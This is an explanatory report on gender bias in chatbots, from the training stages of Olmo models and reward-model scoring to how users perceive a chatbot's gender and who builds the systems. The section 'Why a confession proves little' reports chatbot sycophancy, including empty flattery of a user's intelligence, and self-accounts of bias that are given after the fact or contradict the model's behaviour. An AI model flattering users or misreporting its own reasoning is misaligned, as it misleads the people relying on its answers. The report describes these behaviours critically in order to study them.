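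A more serious difficulty is that the base model cannot follow instructions, so it received unfinished sentences such as "The carpenter is", while the later versions received requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a carpenter". Some of the jump between the base model and the later versions may come from this change of task.

### Four versions of Olmo 3

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied the smaller Olmo 3 model, which has seven billion parameters, before post-training and after each of its three steps: training on example answers, then on preferences, then on tasks with checkable answers. They collected 19,200 short stories about people in 15 occupations from these four versions. Half the prompts stated the character's gender. The other half asked the model to fill in missing details, such as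 a name and gender, and another program then inferred the character's gender from the story.

When the choice was open, each step of post-training raised the odds of a female character, meaning the number of women for every man. They were 2.31 times the base model's odds after example answers, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after checkable tasks. The effect on percentages depends on the starting point:

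| Women in the base model's stories | After example answers | After preference training | After checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 80% | 90% | 92% | 93% |

Most of the increase came with the example answers. The later increases are less certain because the margins of error around the three ratios overlap widely. The ratio for preference training, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.65 to 4.65.

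Occupation affected the character's gender far more than any stage of training did. The odds of a female character were more than a thousand times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter, whereas all of post-training roughly tripled the odds. The statistical model behind these ratios assumes that each training stage changes the odds by the same factor for every occupation, so it could not have detected a change in how the occupations rank. The separate figures for each occupation are better evidence on this point, and in them the occupations dominated by men in the US workforce remained the least likely to get a female character at every stage.

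The Olmo 3 base model already favored women, giving them a larger share than they have in the US workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues checked before choosing their 15. The older OLMo base model instead gave women a smaller share than its training text did, and that text gave them a smaller share than the workforce. The two models learned from different text, but the prompts also differed. Olmo 3 was explicitly asked to choose a gender, while the older model only had to continue a sentence. Neither study can separate the effects of training text and prompt.

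Temperature had a clear effect in this study, which tested a wider range. Raising it from 0.2 to 1 cut the odds of a female character by about 60%, by the study's estimate. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so this drop is expected wherever "woman" was already the likelier choice. An operator's choice of temperature could therefore change the number of women about as much as post-training did.

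Training also changed how varied the stories' content was. The researchers measured variety by turning each story into a vector and calculating the average distance between stories written from the same prompt. When the prompt stated the gender, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied than those about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Training on example answers increased variety by 0.99 standard deviations for stories about men, but by only 0.27 for stories about women. After the two later steps, stories about women were not detectably more varied than in the base model, while stories about men were still far more varied. Stories about women ended up about half a standard deviation less varied than stories about men.

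This gap did not appear when the model chose the gender itself, so the narrowing seems to depend on the prompt specifying a woman. However, a measure of distance can't show what the stories had in common. Post-training also made stories about both genders less positive, but the drop was smaller for stories about women. A model can therefore write about women more often and more favourably while giving them less varied lives.

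### Where the extra women might come from

The largest increase followed training on the example answers, but their surplus of female words is too small to explain it. Gadhia and colleagues counted 2.41 million female words and 2.24 million male ones in this material, a female surplus of 7.7%. A model that simply copied this ratio would produce about 1.08 women for every man, but the odds more than doubled. Mentions of the 15 occupations in the same data referred mostly to men, which would push the model toward men.

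This does not fully rule out the example answers as a source of bias. The program that assigned a gender to each occupation read only the users' requests, but the model learns to write the answers. The engineers mentioned in the requests might be mostly male while those invented in the answers are female. The base model and the later versions also received differently worded prompts, as in the OLMo 7B study, so part of the measured increase may come from the wording rather than from training.

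If post-training selects a character, as in the persona selection theory, the model may also have picked up that character's preference for female protagonists, even if few of the post-training examples included them. Counting words in those examples would then underestimate their effect, but the Olmo 3 study did not test this.

For the older model, the example answers are a more plausible cause. Thaler and colleagues found that 61% of the gendered words near occupations in those answers were male. They suggest that this mix, which is more even than Dolma's, helped raise women's share.

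They also examined the preference data. Male words outnumbered female ones in both the accepted and the rejected answers, but the imbalance was smaller in the accepted answers (12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%). This difference can push a model toward women, even if nobody who wrote or rated the answers intended it. Women's average share rose by about another 17 points at this stage, which fits this explanation, but the researchers did not retrain the model on balanced pairs to confirm it.

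In Olmo 3, most of the increase happened before preference training, so that stage can explain less of it. Gadhia and colleagues did not examine Olmo 3's preference data.

### What reward models score highly

Where developers use a reward model in preference training, a gender bias in its scores could pass into the chatbot.

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on Reddit comments, treating upvotes as a sign of quality. They then submitted the same answer twice, once beginning with "I am a woman" and once with "I am a man". In one test, using a reward model trained on a legal advice forum, the woman's version won about 90% of the time. It beat the same answer with no introduction in 98.8% of cases. When the researchers added "I am a woman" only to the worse answer in each pair, the reward model's accuracy in identifying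 the better answer fell by 18 percentage points, from about 79%.

This bias seems to come mainly from the upvotes. Before preference training, the underlying language models differed in which introduction they favoured, but afterwards they all favoured the woman's. Adding randomly chosen introductions to the training examples, so that the introductions no longer indicated quality, largely removed the gender preference.

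The result may reflect Reddit more than chatbots. On the legal forum, answers introduced with "I am a man" also scored higher than answers with no introduction in about 93% of cases, so some of the advantage may come from personal disclosure in general. On a set of machine-written answers from Anthropic, the reward models scored answers with no introduction highest, and scored the woman's version only equal to the man's or slightly higher. An answer that claims to come from a woman is also quite different from a story about a woman.

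Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested existing reward models on two kinds of sentence pair. In the first kind, both continuations made sense, but one fitted a gender stereotype and the other contradicted it. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 scored the stereotyped version higher significantly more often, and none significantly favoured the other version. The second kind differed only in using "he" or "she". Six models leaned toward the male version, four leaned toward the female one, and six showed no clear lean.

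A general preference for women is therefore uncommon among these reward models, so they are unlikely to explain all the extra women in chatbots' stories. They could more easily help stereotypes survive. ArmoRM-8B would have seemed unbiased to a developer who checked only pronouns, because it had almost no preference between "he" and "she". Yet it chose the stereotyped continuation about two-thirds of the time, the highest rate among the five models that the researchers studied closely.

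Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench, a standard test of their quality, tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more, but Ghazaryan and Dönmez found no such improvement for gender. Some of the individual results are fragile. Skywork-8B, for instance, favoured the male version in 73% of pronoun pairs, but in only 61% after a change to the instructions. The researchers did not train chatbots with these scores, so it is unknown how much of the bias the chatbots would acquire.

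Pre-training can also affect the preference-training stage, because a reward model starts as a language model with its own pre-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Google's Gemma with others built on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Across ten models, those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. The difference was already present in the language models before preference training.

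This test measured values rather than gender, though its two groups of words resemble a familiar stereotype of men and women. Its result seems to conflict with the Reddit experiment, in which different language models ended up with the same bias. One explanation is that preferences override what a model learned earlier only when their signal is strong and consistent, as it apparently was with the upvotes. Otherwise, associations from pre-training may survive in the reward model and influence the chatbot a second time.

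### More women, in the same order

Commercial chatbots show the same combination as the open models. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to write the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. They inferred the main character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. On average, every model gave men a smaller share than they have in the US workforce, by 14 to 29 percentage points.

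The researchers also ranked the occupations from most male to most female in each model's output and compared the result with two other rankings, one from labour statistics and one from a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each job seemed. For all ten models, the order was closer to the ratings than to the statistics. With Google's Gemma 2 27B, about 86% of pairs of occupations were in the same order as in the ratings, against 81% for the labour statistics. The difference was smaller for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the ratings and the statistics presumably give similar rankings, so this is modest evidence that the models follow stereotypes rather than actual employment. It is much stronger evidence that the old order of occupations persisted even though the models produced so many women.

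Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training added the female leads to models' stories. They point to GPT-2 XL, which predates the widespread use of post-training and wrote 82% of its stories with a male lead. That comparison is weak by itself, because GPT-2 XL also differs from current models in its size and training text. The two Olmo studies are better evidence, since each compares versions of one model.

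A developer can therefore increase the share of women in a model's output without reducing stereotyping, or the reverse. If half of the carpenters and nearly all of the nurses in a model's stories are women, both jobs have a higher share of women than in the actual workforce, but the stories still present nursing as more of a woman's job than carpentry.

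## Whose voice does a chatbot have when nobody gives it a gender?

Women make up a larger share of the characters in chatbots' stories than of the workforce, but people who have to give ChatGPT a gender mostly choose male. The gender people perceive in a chatbot is also a separate question from how it draws itself or whether it assumes an unknown user is a man, and the evidence on these questions is mixed.

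### How people hear it

*ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (Wong and Kim, 2023) reported five experiments with 1,552 people. In the first, participants watched a roughly one-minute video in which ChatGPT gave information, wrote an email, helped with computer code or summarised an article. Of those who then had to choose between male and female, 75% chose male.

That question did not let participants answer that a chatbot has no gender. In the next experiment, some participants could also choose "neutral", and 93% of them did, while 7% chose male and none chose female. Most people, then, do not think of ChatGPT as a man, though they tend to choose male if they have to pick a gender.

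Asking people to name a chatbot is a less direct way to measure the same tendency. Wong and Kim told 400 people only that ChatGPT was an AI chatbot that could hold conversations, and asked what human first name they would give it. By the participants' own classification, 69% of the names were male, 16.5% were female and the rest were neither. The most popular name was Chad, perhaps because it sounds like "chat", but even without the names beginning with "Ch", 78% of the gendered names were male.

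The last experiment reversed the result. Half of its 300 participants watched ChatGPT summarise a text, and the other half watched it give a user emotional support, as a therapist might. Only 31% of the second group placed it on the male side of an eight-point scale. Wong and Kim explain that people associate competence with men and warmth with women, so the task a chatbot performs influences the gender they attribute to it. The paper prints the scale's labels in the opposite order to the one its results imply. This is probably a misprint, since the paper's interpretation agrees with the other experiments, but the evidence for the reversed result depends on that scale alone.

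Wong and Kim also considered a simpler explanation, that people may treat "male" as the default for anything of unclear gender. People who see a face in an electrical socket or a kettle, for example, usually see a male one. This would not explain why emotional support changed the answer, but it could explain much of the lean toward male in the other experiments. In older research on reading, about 75% of participants assumed a character with a gender-neutral name was a man when the story gave no other clue. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but ChatGPT's 75% in a forced choice could have arisen without an especially masculine voice.

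Those participants watched videos or read a one-line description. In the experiment that Fadaei and colleagues ran in October 2026, people chatted with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5 themselves. A random draw set the gender instruction and the topic of each chat: sports, relationships, commuting or nothing in particular. The 5,264 usable conversations gave these averages:

| Style the system prompt asked for | Average rating (0 = very masculine, 6 = very feminine) |
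|---|---|
| Very masculine | 1.76 |
| Moderately masculine | 1.98 |
| Slightly masculine | 2.27 |
| Neither masculine nor feminine | 2.73 |
| Slightly feminine | 3.52 |
| Moderately feminine | 3.88 |
| Very feminine | 4.27 |

The neutral prompt's average rating is 0.27 points below the midpoint of 3. With 737 conversations, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.30, so the difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the median rating was exactly 3. Two people rating partners with this prompt would typically differ by more than a point. Wong and Kim found a difference of similar size, 0.17 standard deviations, on a seven-point scale with a neutral middle.

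The averages for the two extreme prompts are almost equally far from the midpoint, at 1.24 below and 1.27 above, so participants did not simply hear every chatbot as masculine. The neutral style, however, is closer to "slightly masculine" (0.46 points away) than to "slightly feminine" (0.79 points away). Fadaei and colleagues connect this with the old feminist argument that people treat masculinity as the default, so a style with no obvious gender cues still sounds a little male. Women rated the neutral partners as slightly more masculine than men did, though the difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

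The neutral chats still do not show a default persona, because a model told to sound neutral is playing a role, as is one told to sound very feminine. The system prompt also told the model to write short, informal messages like a real person's and not to give polished or structured answers, which removed much of the style familiar to users of ordinary chatbots. To measure the default, researchers would have to leave gender out of the instructions and let the chatbot answer as it normally does.

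Participants described the cues they used to judge gender. Models with feminine prompts wrote longer messages that included "aww" and "sweetie", which some people found warm and others infantilising. Models with masculine prompts were brief and direct, which came across as logical or rude. The topic also mattered. Models with masculine prompts seemed most masculine in conversations about sports and least masculine in those about relationships. One woman counted football as a masculine cue, then remembered that she had watched a game herself the day before.

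### How it draws itself

Daniel Paleka's portraits of ChatGPT as a white man with glasses date from 2025, just after OpenAI released the image generator in GPT-4o. Gizmodo reports that Paleka considered three explanations. OpenAI might have deliberately chosen a default person to keep the generator from producing real people's faces. Its staff might have made the portrait resemble a particular person as an inside joke. Or the man might have emerged unintentionally from the training data.

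A default person meant to prevent lookalikes should appear in all sorts of pictures, while a joke about ChatGPT's identity would probably affect only its self-portraits. Paleka's pictures were all self-portraits, so they can't show which explanation is right. Their similarity is also a poor guide to how strongly the model associated itself with men. A generator that always draws the most likely person will draw a man every time, even if men are only slightly more likely, just as a classifier that always gives its best guess labels every cook of unclear gender a woman.

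The request also contributed, because Paleka had asked for a human. When two Gizmodo journalists instead asked ChatGPT how it would conceive of itself, it described something without a gender both times: a glowing entity made of flowing data to one, and "a kind of mirror and collaborator" to the other.

A different wording can even produce a woman. BlueSky Thinking's *The ChatGPT Selfies That Capture The Myth Of Neutral Technology* (2026) describes how ChatGPT, when asked for a selfie, drew a dark-haired young woman in her bedroom. When asked why, it answered that young women are common in casual selfies online. That is plausible, and it would mean that the word "selfie" led ChatGPT to draw a woman. OpenAI may also have changed the image generator since Paleka's test. One report is not enough to tell which explanation is right, or to show that ChatGPT's self-image has changed from male to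 female.

### Does a chatbot mansplain?

Some complaints are about a chatbot's manner rather than its face or name. Mansplaining usually means a man explaining something to a woman in an overconfident or condescending way, but people also use the word more loosely. ISRAEL21c's *Why is ChatGPT mansplaining finances to women?* applies it to biased financial advice, which could be a problem even if the tone were respectful.

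*Mansplainable AI*, a master's thesis by Nova (2024) at the University of Waterloo, tested mansplaining as a manner of speaking. It defines mansplaining by three features, none of which requires the explainer to be male: explaining condescendingly to someone who already knows the subject, being confident despite incomplete or incorrect knowledge, and seeking dominance in the conversation.

The 108 participants (53 men, 49 women and six non-binary people) each gave a chatbot three ambiguous sentences. The chatbot scored how positive each sentence was from 1 to 10 and explained the score. Participants had written most of the sentences themselves, so the study was a fairly good test of whether the chatbot seemed condescending when it explained people's own writing to them.

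Nova built three versions on an OpenAI model and randomly assigned participants to them. One had instructions to be overconfident, wordy and condescending, and introduced an explanation with "As someone with a profound background such as myself". The default version had no instructions about style and gave plain reasons for its scores. A compassionate version hedged with phrases such as "I think" and "could be seen as", and said that other people might read the sentence differently.

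Participants found the condescending version more dominant, patronising and unfriendly than the others. *Mansplainable AI* also reports that women in particular felt this version believed it knew more than they did. Complaints about the default version were milder: people thought it less considerate than the compassionate one, and women thought it more confident than men did. Only 32 men and women used the default version, so the comparison between them rests on few people. The experiment shows that a chatbot can make people feel patronised when it is instructed to be condescending. It is much weaker evidence that an ordinary chatbot does this.

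The experiment also could not show that confident explanation is a male trait, because its design already linked gender to communication style. The instructions for the compassionate version drew on earlier literature suggesting that women hedge more than men.

Research on people gives mixed evidence. *Mansplaining isn't just for men, new study suggests* (Young, 2025) describes studies by Erik Santoro and Hazel Rose Markus with women in the United States. In a pilot study, women said that men gave them unsolicited, prescriptive advice more often than other women did. This is evidence of a difference between men and women, but it is based on women's impressions, not a count of conversations. The researchers then had 431 women exchange text messages with a man about stress during the Covid-19 pandemic. Women whose partner gave three pieces of advice felt less respected, less powerful and less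 listened to than those whose partner asked three questions.

Another 1,835 women read about a co-worker who gave such advice about getting promoted. They expected to feel just as diminished when the co-worker was a woman as when he was a man, but they were less likely to think that stereotypes about women had played a part in the woman's advice. This suggests that a condescending chatbot could make a woman feel diminished whether or not she heard it as male. Calling the behaviour "mansplaining" adds an interpretation of its cause, which the unpleasant experience alone can't confirm.

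The stereotype is also less consistent than the word "mansplaining" suggests. Nova's instructions for mansplaining specified long-winded answers, but when Fadaei and colleagues told models to sound masculine, the messages became shorter, while feminine prompts made them longer. A chatbot that gives a long, confident answer to a simple question therefore fits the cliché of the mansplainer but contradicts the cliché that men are terse.

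*Do Large Language Models Understand Mansplaining?* (Perez Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2024) found that the language models of the time could identify mansplaining only to some extent, and sometimes praised men for giving women unsolicited advice. This finding concerns models' opinions about how people talk to each other, rather than the models' own manner of speaking.

### Whom it takes the user to be

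The best available collection of examples of how a chatbot imagines its users comes from an informal experiment on LinkedIn. Kieran Snyder asked ChatGPT's new image generator to draw her at work, using everything it knew about her. It drew a Black woman, although Snyder is white. More than 1,500 people sent her their own results. Snyder's *ChatGPT made pictures of 1,125 people at work* analyses those that came from the same generator and included its explanation of its assumptions.

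Many women received pictures of men, and several Black, Asian and Latino people received pictures of white people. When users asked why, ChatGPT often described the choice as "neutral" or "generic". It once called a male figure "a neutral, generalized choice based on available references".

Yet Black women, nearly all in their thirties, were the most common result. They appeared in 43% of the pictures, but only about 5% of the people who shared pictures were Black women in their thirties. Four recurring types made up 83% of the collection: a happy Black woman with a laptop, a white woman who loves cats, and two kinds of white man in technology. About 20% of the participants were Asian, but only some 15 of the 1,125 pictures showed anyone who looked East or South Asian. Snyder suspects that the Black women result from an attempt to cover up a bias toward white men in the underlying data, and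 that this happens when the chatbot reads a person as something other than neutral, for instance because of a job in human resources. The pictures do not test this guess about OpenAI's methods.

The collection has weaknesses. Participants saw Snyder's surprising picture before sending their own, and people with a funny or insulting result had more reason to take part. The pictures show that ChatGPT repeatedly drew women as men, but Snyder gives no count. The collection still makes an inside joke a less convincing explanation for Paleka's portraits, because stock characters also appeared when ChatGPT was drawing somebody else.

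A chatbot can guess a user's gender from text alone. *Language Models Model Us* found that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, could accurately infer demographic information about people from their essays. Pre-training encourages this ability because men and women differ somewhat in what they write about and how, so inferring the writer's gender helps a model predict the next word. When the text contains little evidence of gender, the guess depends mostly on who usually writes that kind of text.

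Suppose men write 80% of the posts on a programming forum and a model has learned this. Before it reads a post, the odds are 4 to 1 that the author is a man. If the post contains a phrase that women use twice as often as men, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance that the author is a man. A model that has to choose between "he" and "she" will therefore choose "he", even though the phrase is evidence that the author is a woman.

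In November 2025, the news site TechCrunch reported cases in which a chatbot assumed that a woman's work was a man's. Such a mistake may be evidence of gender bias, because the chatbot makes it before anyone has accused it of anything and could have written "they" or "the author" instead. But one case doesn't show how often this happens. A chatbot that guessed at random would misgender half of all women, and people publish the cases in which it guessed wrong.

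Repetition would help. If a chatbot read work by ten women in separate conversations and chose each pronoun by coin toss, it would call all ten "he" only once in 1,024 attempts. But if it said "he" 80% of the time, in line with the forum's membership, it would get all ten wrong about 11% of the time. A more informative method is a paired test, in which researchers submit the same piece of work many times, with a man's name, a woman's name or no name, and count the pronouns in the answers.

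### Why a confession proves little

Users who catch a chatbot in such a mistake often ask whether it is sexist, and sometimes it says yes. The admission can be long and specific and sound like an insider's account, but the model produces it the same way as any other text, by continuing the conversation. After several angry messages about sexism, an apology with supporting reasons is a likely continuation, whether or not the accusation is correct. The model can produce that apology without determining why it wrote "he" earlier.

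Chatbots also tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *AI's Advice to Women?* (Jagielnicka, 2026) cites an estimate that AI models are about 49% more sycophantic than people. It also mentions a previously unused ChatGPT account where the chatbot, asked to rate its user's intelligence, answered that the person was "clearly above average intellectually", although it had nothing to judge by. A chatbot can also admit to bias without evidence. One way to check such an admission is to open a new conversation and accuse the chatbot of the opposite bias. If it admits to that as well, neither admission is good evidence of bias.

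A chatbot's denials of gender bias are no more reliable. PsyPost's *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases* describes research in which GPT-4's moral judgements of particular scenarios depended on gender. When the researchers then asked it directly, twenty times, to rank the kinds of wrongdoing involved, it ranked them by physical harm and stated that gender did not matter.

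Post-training may widen this gap between what a model says about gender and what it does. AI Snake Oil's *Quantifying ChatGPT’s gender bias* argues that OpenAI's training methods could correct explicit bias but not implicit bias. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still gave wrong answers to 26–34% of test questions whose correct answers contradicted a gender stereotype, even though both had probably seen the answers during training. Although those models are old, the reasoning applies to newer ones, because training can teach a chatbot to say the right things about equality without changing which pronoun it chooses for an engineer.

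The same caution applies to ChatGPT's explanations of its pictures. After drawing a woman as a man, it told her that a male figure was the "neutral" choice. That was a plausible reason given after the fact, and the picture itself is better evidence of bias. An explanation that blames male programmers may likewise repeat criticism of the technology industry from the training data, so it can't establish where the bias came from.

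## Does that voice come from the people who build the chatbot?

Some critics argue that a chatbot has the outlook of its makers. They say that most AI developers are men, many from similar social backgrounds, and that these developers choose the training data, write the persona and decide which answers are good. They reason that people make such decisions from their own point of view, so the chatbot speaks from that point of view too. The makeup of the workforce is easy to check. It is harder to check whether developers gave a chatbot a masculine outlook, because men also wrote much of the text that chatbots learn from, and the outlook could have come from that text instead.

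### Who develops AI

In August 2026, LinkedIn reported that women made up 26% of people hired into AI jobs in the United States in 2025, compared with 50% of those hired into other occupations. WomenTech Network's *200+ sourced findings, US and global* explains that other figures differ because they count different people. *Are women missing out on tech jobs?* (Bowman, 2026) gives men's share of engineering and head-of-AI positions, and *Only 30 pc professionals in AI are women* (The Hitavada, 2026) reports estimates from UN Women.

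| Who is counted | Women's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US professionals in AI, 2025 | 34.3% | WomenTech Network |
| AI professionals worldwide, 2024 | 30.5% | WomenTech Network |
| New hires into US AI jobs, 2025 | 26% | LinkedIn |
| People in engineering positions | 24% | Bowman |
| Heads of AI | 20% | Bowman |
| People in AI research roles worldwide | 16% | The Hitavada |
| Top AI executives at AI companies, 27 countries | 13% | LinkedIn |

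The share is somewhat higher in a few countries, such as Saudi Arabia, where women are 32.3% of AI researchers and developers, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds no country close to parity. So the first step holds, at least for gender.

None of these figures describes the people who decide how ChatGPT or Gemini talks. That group is much smaller and could have a different gender makeup. For example, a company might employ mostly male engineers and mostly female persona writers.

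### Whom designers imagine

Developers' gender matters here only if it affects what they do at work. In *Characterizing the Default Persona During Design*, Sim, Radka and colleagues (2025) studied an early point in design, when somebody pictures the future user. They asked participants to imagine a user of one of four products: a health-tracking watch, a home security system, a social media platform or glasses that overlay virtual content on the real world. Participants named this user and described an average day in the user's life. They did not know that the study was about gender, so the researchers could see which pronouns they chose spontaneously.

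| Participants | All who imagined a woman | Women who did | Men who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public (213 people) | 29.6% | 44.2% | 13.5% |
| Master's students, mostly experienced in software (34) | 23.5% | – | – |
| Software and product professionals (182) | 24.2% | 50.0% | 17.5% |

The professionals were only slightly less likely than the general public to imagine a woman, so the default male user seems to be a common cultural habit that developers share rather than one specific to the technology industry. The habit was weakest for social media, which 56% of the general public and 42.6% of the professionals imagined a woman using. Social media was also the only product that clearly more women than men had wanted in an earlier survey. But interest in the product did not fully explain the habit. Women and men had been about equally interested in the security system, yet 87.5% of the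 professionals who were given that product imagined a man using it.

The participants' own gender also made a large difference. In the professional sample of 144 men and 34 women, more than four in five men imagined a man, while women imagined men and women equally often. If half the group had been women and both genders had kept the same habits, about 34% of the imagined users would have been women, up from 24% but still less than half.

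This is good evidence that developers' gender can influence design, though the figure for professional women is based on few people. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot's voice, because none of the four products was a chatbot and a developer can picture a male user without writing a male character. The finding applies more directly to chatbots that assume an unknown user is a man.

### When somebody writes the character

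The influence of a chatbot's makers is easiest to see when we know who wrote its character. In 2016 the New York startup Kasisto launched MyKAI, or KAI, a chatbot that answered questions about a user's spending and bank balance. The company had hired Jacqueline Feldman, who had studied English literature at Yale, to write the chatbot's personality. Engadget's *How we trained AI to be sexist* describes how she made KAI neither female nor male. She disliked the jokes other companies had written for their female assistants, and thought they often demeaned the character telling them. KAI's jokes were about being a machine. When asked whether it believed in love, it compared unconditional love to an infinite loop. When users made advances, it told them to stop bothering it or to get back to banking.

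Kasisto co-founder Dror Oren told Wong (*Designing a chatbot*, 2017) that the company had hired a woman to help create a gender-neutral bot, KAI, and wanted users to focus on the task rather than the personality. If a user asked whether KAI was male or female, it replied, "As a bot, I'm not a human. But I learn. That's machine learning."

KAI shows that developers can decide what a chatbot sounds like, but not that a writer's gender determines the result. Deborah Harrison, one of the writers of Microsoft's assistant Cortana, told Engadget that her team had considered both genders and chosen female because they felt people perceive women as more helpful. So women worked on a genderless character at Kasisto and a female-coded one at Microsoft. The difference fits the companies' aims better than the writers' gender. Oren said that KAI's behavior reflected Kasisto's values as a company.

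A company also has only partial control over its chatbot's character. The makers of Kip, an office-purchasing chatbot, considered several animals for its face and chose a penguin because people tend to see bears as male and rabbits as female. Wong reports that users often gave the penguin a gender anyway.

A chatbot's answers may reflect the views of one powerful person. In July 2025, news reports described Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, looking up Musk's opinions before it answered. A chatbot that does this takes its position from that search, so its answer need not reflect the average outlook of xAI's engineers or the training text. This is not evidence about male developers in general, since Musk's opinions presumably mattered because of his position at the company.

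### The authors of the training text

The main rival explanation is that a chatbot's outlook comes from the people who wrote its training data. In *Who Authors the Internet?*, Kuntz and Silva (2023) estimated that women wrote 26.5% of the training data for GPT-3, a predecessor of the language model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

OpenAI had published the names and proportions of its sources but had not listed the documents or their authors. So the two University of Pittsburgh researchers looked for a published statistic for each source that could stand in for women's share of the writing.

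| Source | Share of training data | Estimated share by women | What the estimate uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a large copy of the web | 60% | 19% | Average for patent holders, Wikipedia editors and journalists |
| Pages linked from popular Reddit posts | 22% | 31% | Women's share of Reddit users |
| Two collections of books | 16% | 50% | Authors of recently published books |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 9% | Women's share of Wikipedia editors worldwide |

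Multiplying each estimate by the weight of its source and adding the results gives

0.60 × 19 + 0.22 × 31 + 0.16 × 50 + 0.03 × 9 ≈ 26.5

The first row has the largest effect on the total, and it is the least reliable. Patents, Wikipedia and news sites were the largest identifiable sources in a filtered version of Common Crawl, but the 25 biggest websites supplied only about 1% of its text. Kuntz and Silva had to assume that the other 99% had a similar mix of authors. They note that blogs, for example, would lean toward women. If women had written 40% of the Common Crawl text instead of 19%, their share of the total would be 39%.

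The Reddit row has a different weakness. It measures who selected the text more than who wrote it, because the training data contained the pages that Reddit users linked to, not the users' own posts. Kuntz and Silva acknowledge these weaknesses and consider the need to guess their main finding, since nobody outside the company could do much better unless it disclosed more.

The 73.5% estimate makes it plausible that men's writing shaped what the model treats as normal, but it can't show which of the many writers in the data the Assistant's manner came from. Even a precise figure would not mean that a chatbot speaks as a man 73.5% of the time.

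It is also almost the same as women's 26% share of new AI hires in the United States. People who blame developers and people who blame the training text would both expect a chatbot to lean toward men, so finding that it does supports neither explanation over the other.

### An experiment with programmers and data

To separate the two causes, researchers have to change one and leave the other alone. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) did this in *Biased Programmers?* with about 400 machine learning engineers, mostly from a university bootcamp and the rest freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of information found in a job application. The programs then made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew.

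The researchers randomly gave some engineers representative training data and others a biased sample. *Biased Programmers or Biased Data* (2020), a short account of the experiment, describes the biased sample as people who fit common expectations about who is good at mathematics. Two more groups got the biased data, one with a reminder that algorithms can be biased and the other with the reminder and a plain guide to correcting the problem. The researchers measured gender bias with a paired test that changed only the candidate's gender.

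Most of the bias in the predictions came from the data. About a third of the improvement from better data came from engineers working longer and responding more to rewards when they had it. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The technical guide reduced bias for engineers who understood it, but most did not, and those who didn't produced worse programs than engineers who had received only the reminder.

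Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women wrote less biased programs than men, or that minority engineers did better than others. Scoring low on a test of unconscious associations between gender and careers did not help either. This counts against the idea that a male programmer simply transfers his attitudes into his code. VentureBeat's headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, suggests the opposite, but the article reports that individuals were about equally biased across race, ethnicity and gender.

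The headline apparently refers to another result. Two men's programs tended to make the same mistakes, so combining their predictions did less good than combining a man's with a woman's. If two programs make errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of r, the average of their predictions has an error variance of

(1 + r) / 2

In a hypothetical example, averaging reduces the variance only to 0.9 when two men's errors have a correlation of 0.8, but to 0.6 when a man's and a woman's errors have a correlation of 0.2. A mixed team can therefore be more accurate even when the women on it are no less biased than the men.

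The experiment has an important limit when applied to chatbots. The researchers gave the engineers their data, whereas the argument about chatbot developers is that they choose their own. If a mostly male team picks a skewed collection of text, the team's decision biases the model through the data. The engineers also had a fixed goal, an accurate test score, while people who train a chatbot have to decide what a good answer sounds like.

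### Whose opinions models express

Contractors, rather than a chatbot's developers, do much of the work of judging its answers. In an early survey-based study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. They found that models' opinions resembled those of the contractors.

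Their score is based on how far one set of answers would have to shift to match the other. Suppose a question has four ordered answers, and half of a group chooses the first and half the second, while a model always chooses the first. Half the group's answers are one step away from the model's, so the average distance is 0.5. The largest possible distance is 3 steps, so the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. A perfect match would score 1.

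Models that had only gone through pre-training gave opinions closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. These groups resembled OpenAI's published description of its contractors, who were mostly young, college-educated, and white or Southeast Asian. Almost none were over 65, an age group whose opinions all the models matched poorly.

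The scores only partly fit the idea that a model adopts its raters' views. OpenAI's davinci, which had no feedback training, scored 0.774 for its match with liberals and 0.772 with very conservative people. The later text-davinci-003, which had feedback training, scored 0.721 and 0.661. It was further from both groups, and closer to liberals only relative to very conservative people. One reason is that it often put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, while people in any group disagree with each other. Santurkar and colleagues warn that they cannot infer from this resemblance who trained OpenAI's commercial systems. AI21's feedback-trained model showed no such change.

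The models are long out of date, and the most noticeable contrasts involved politics, income, education and religion rather than gender. The study is still useful because it identifies people who could influence a chatbot but aren't counted in statistics about AI engineers.

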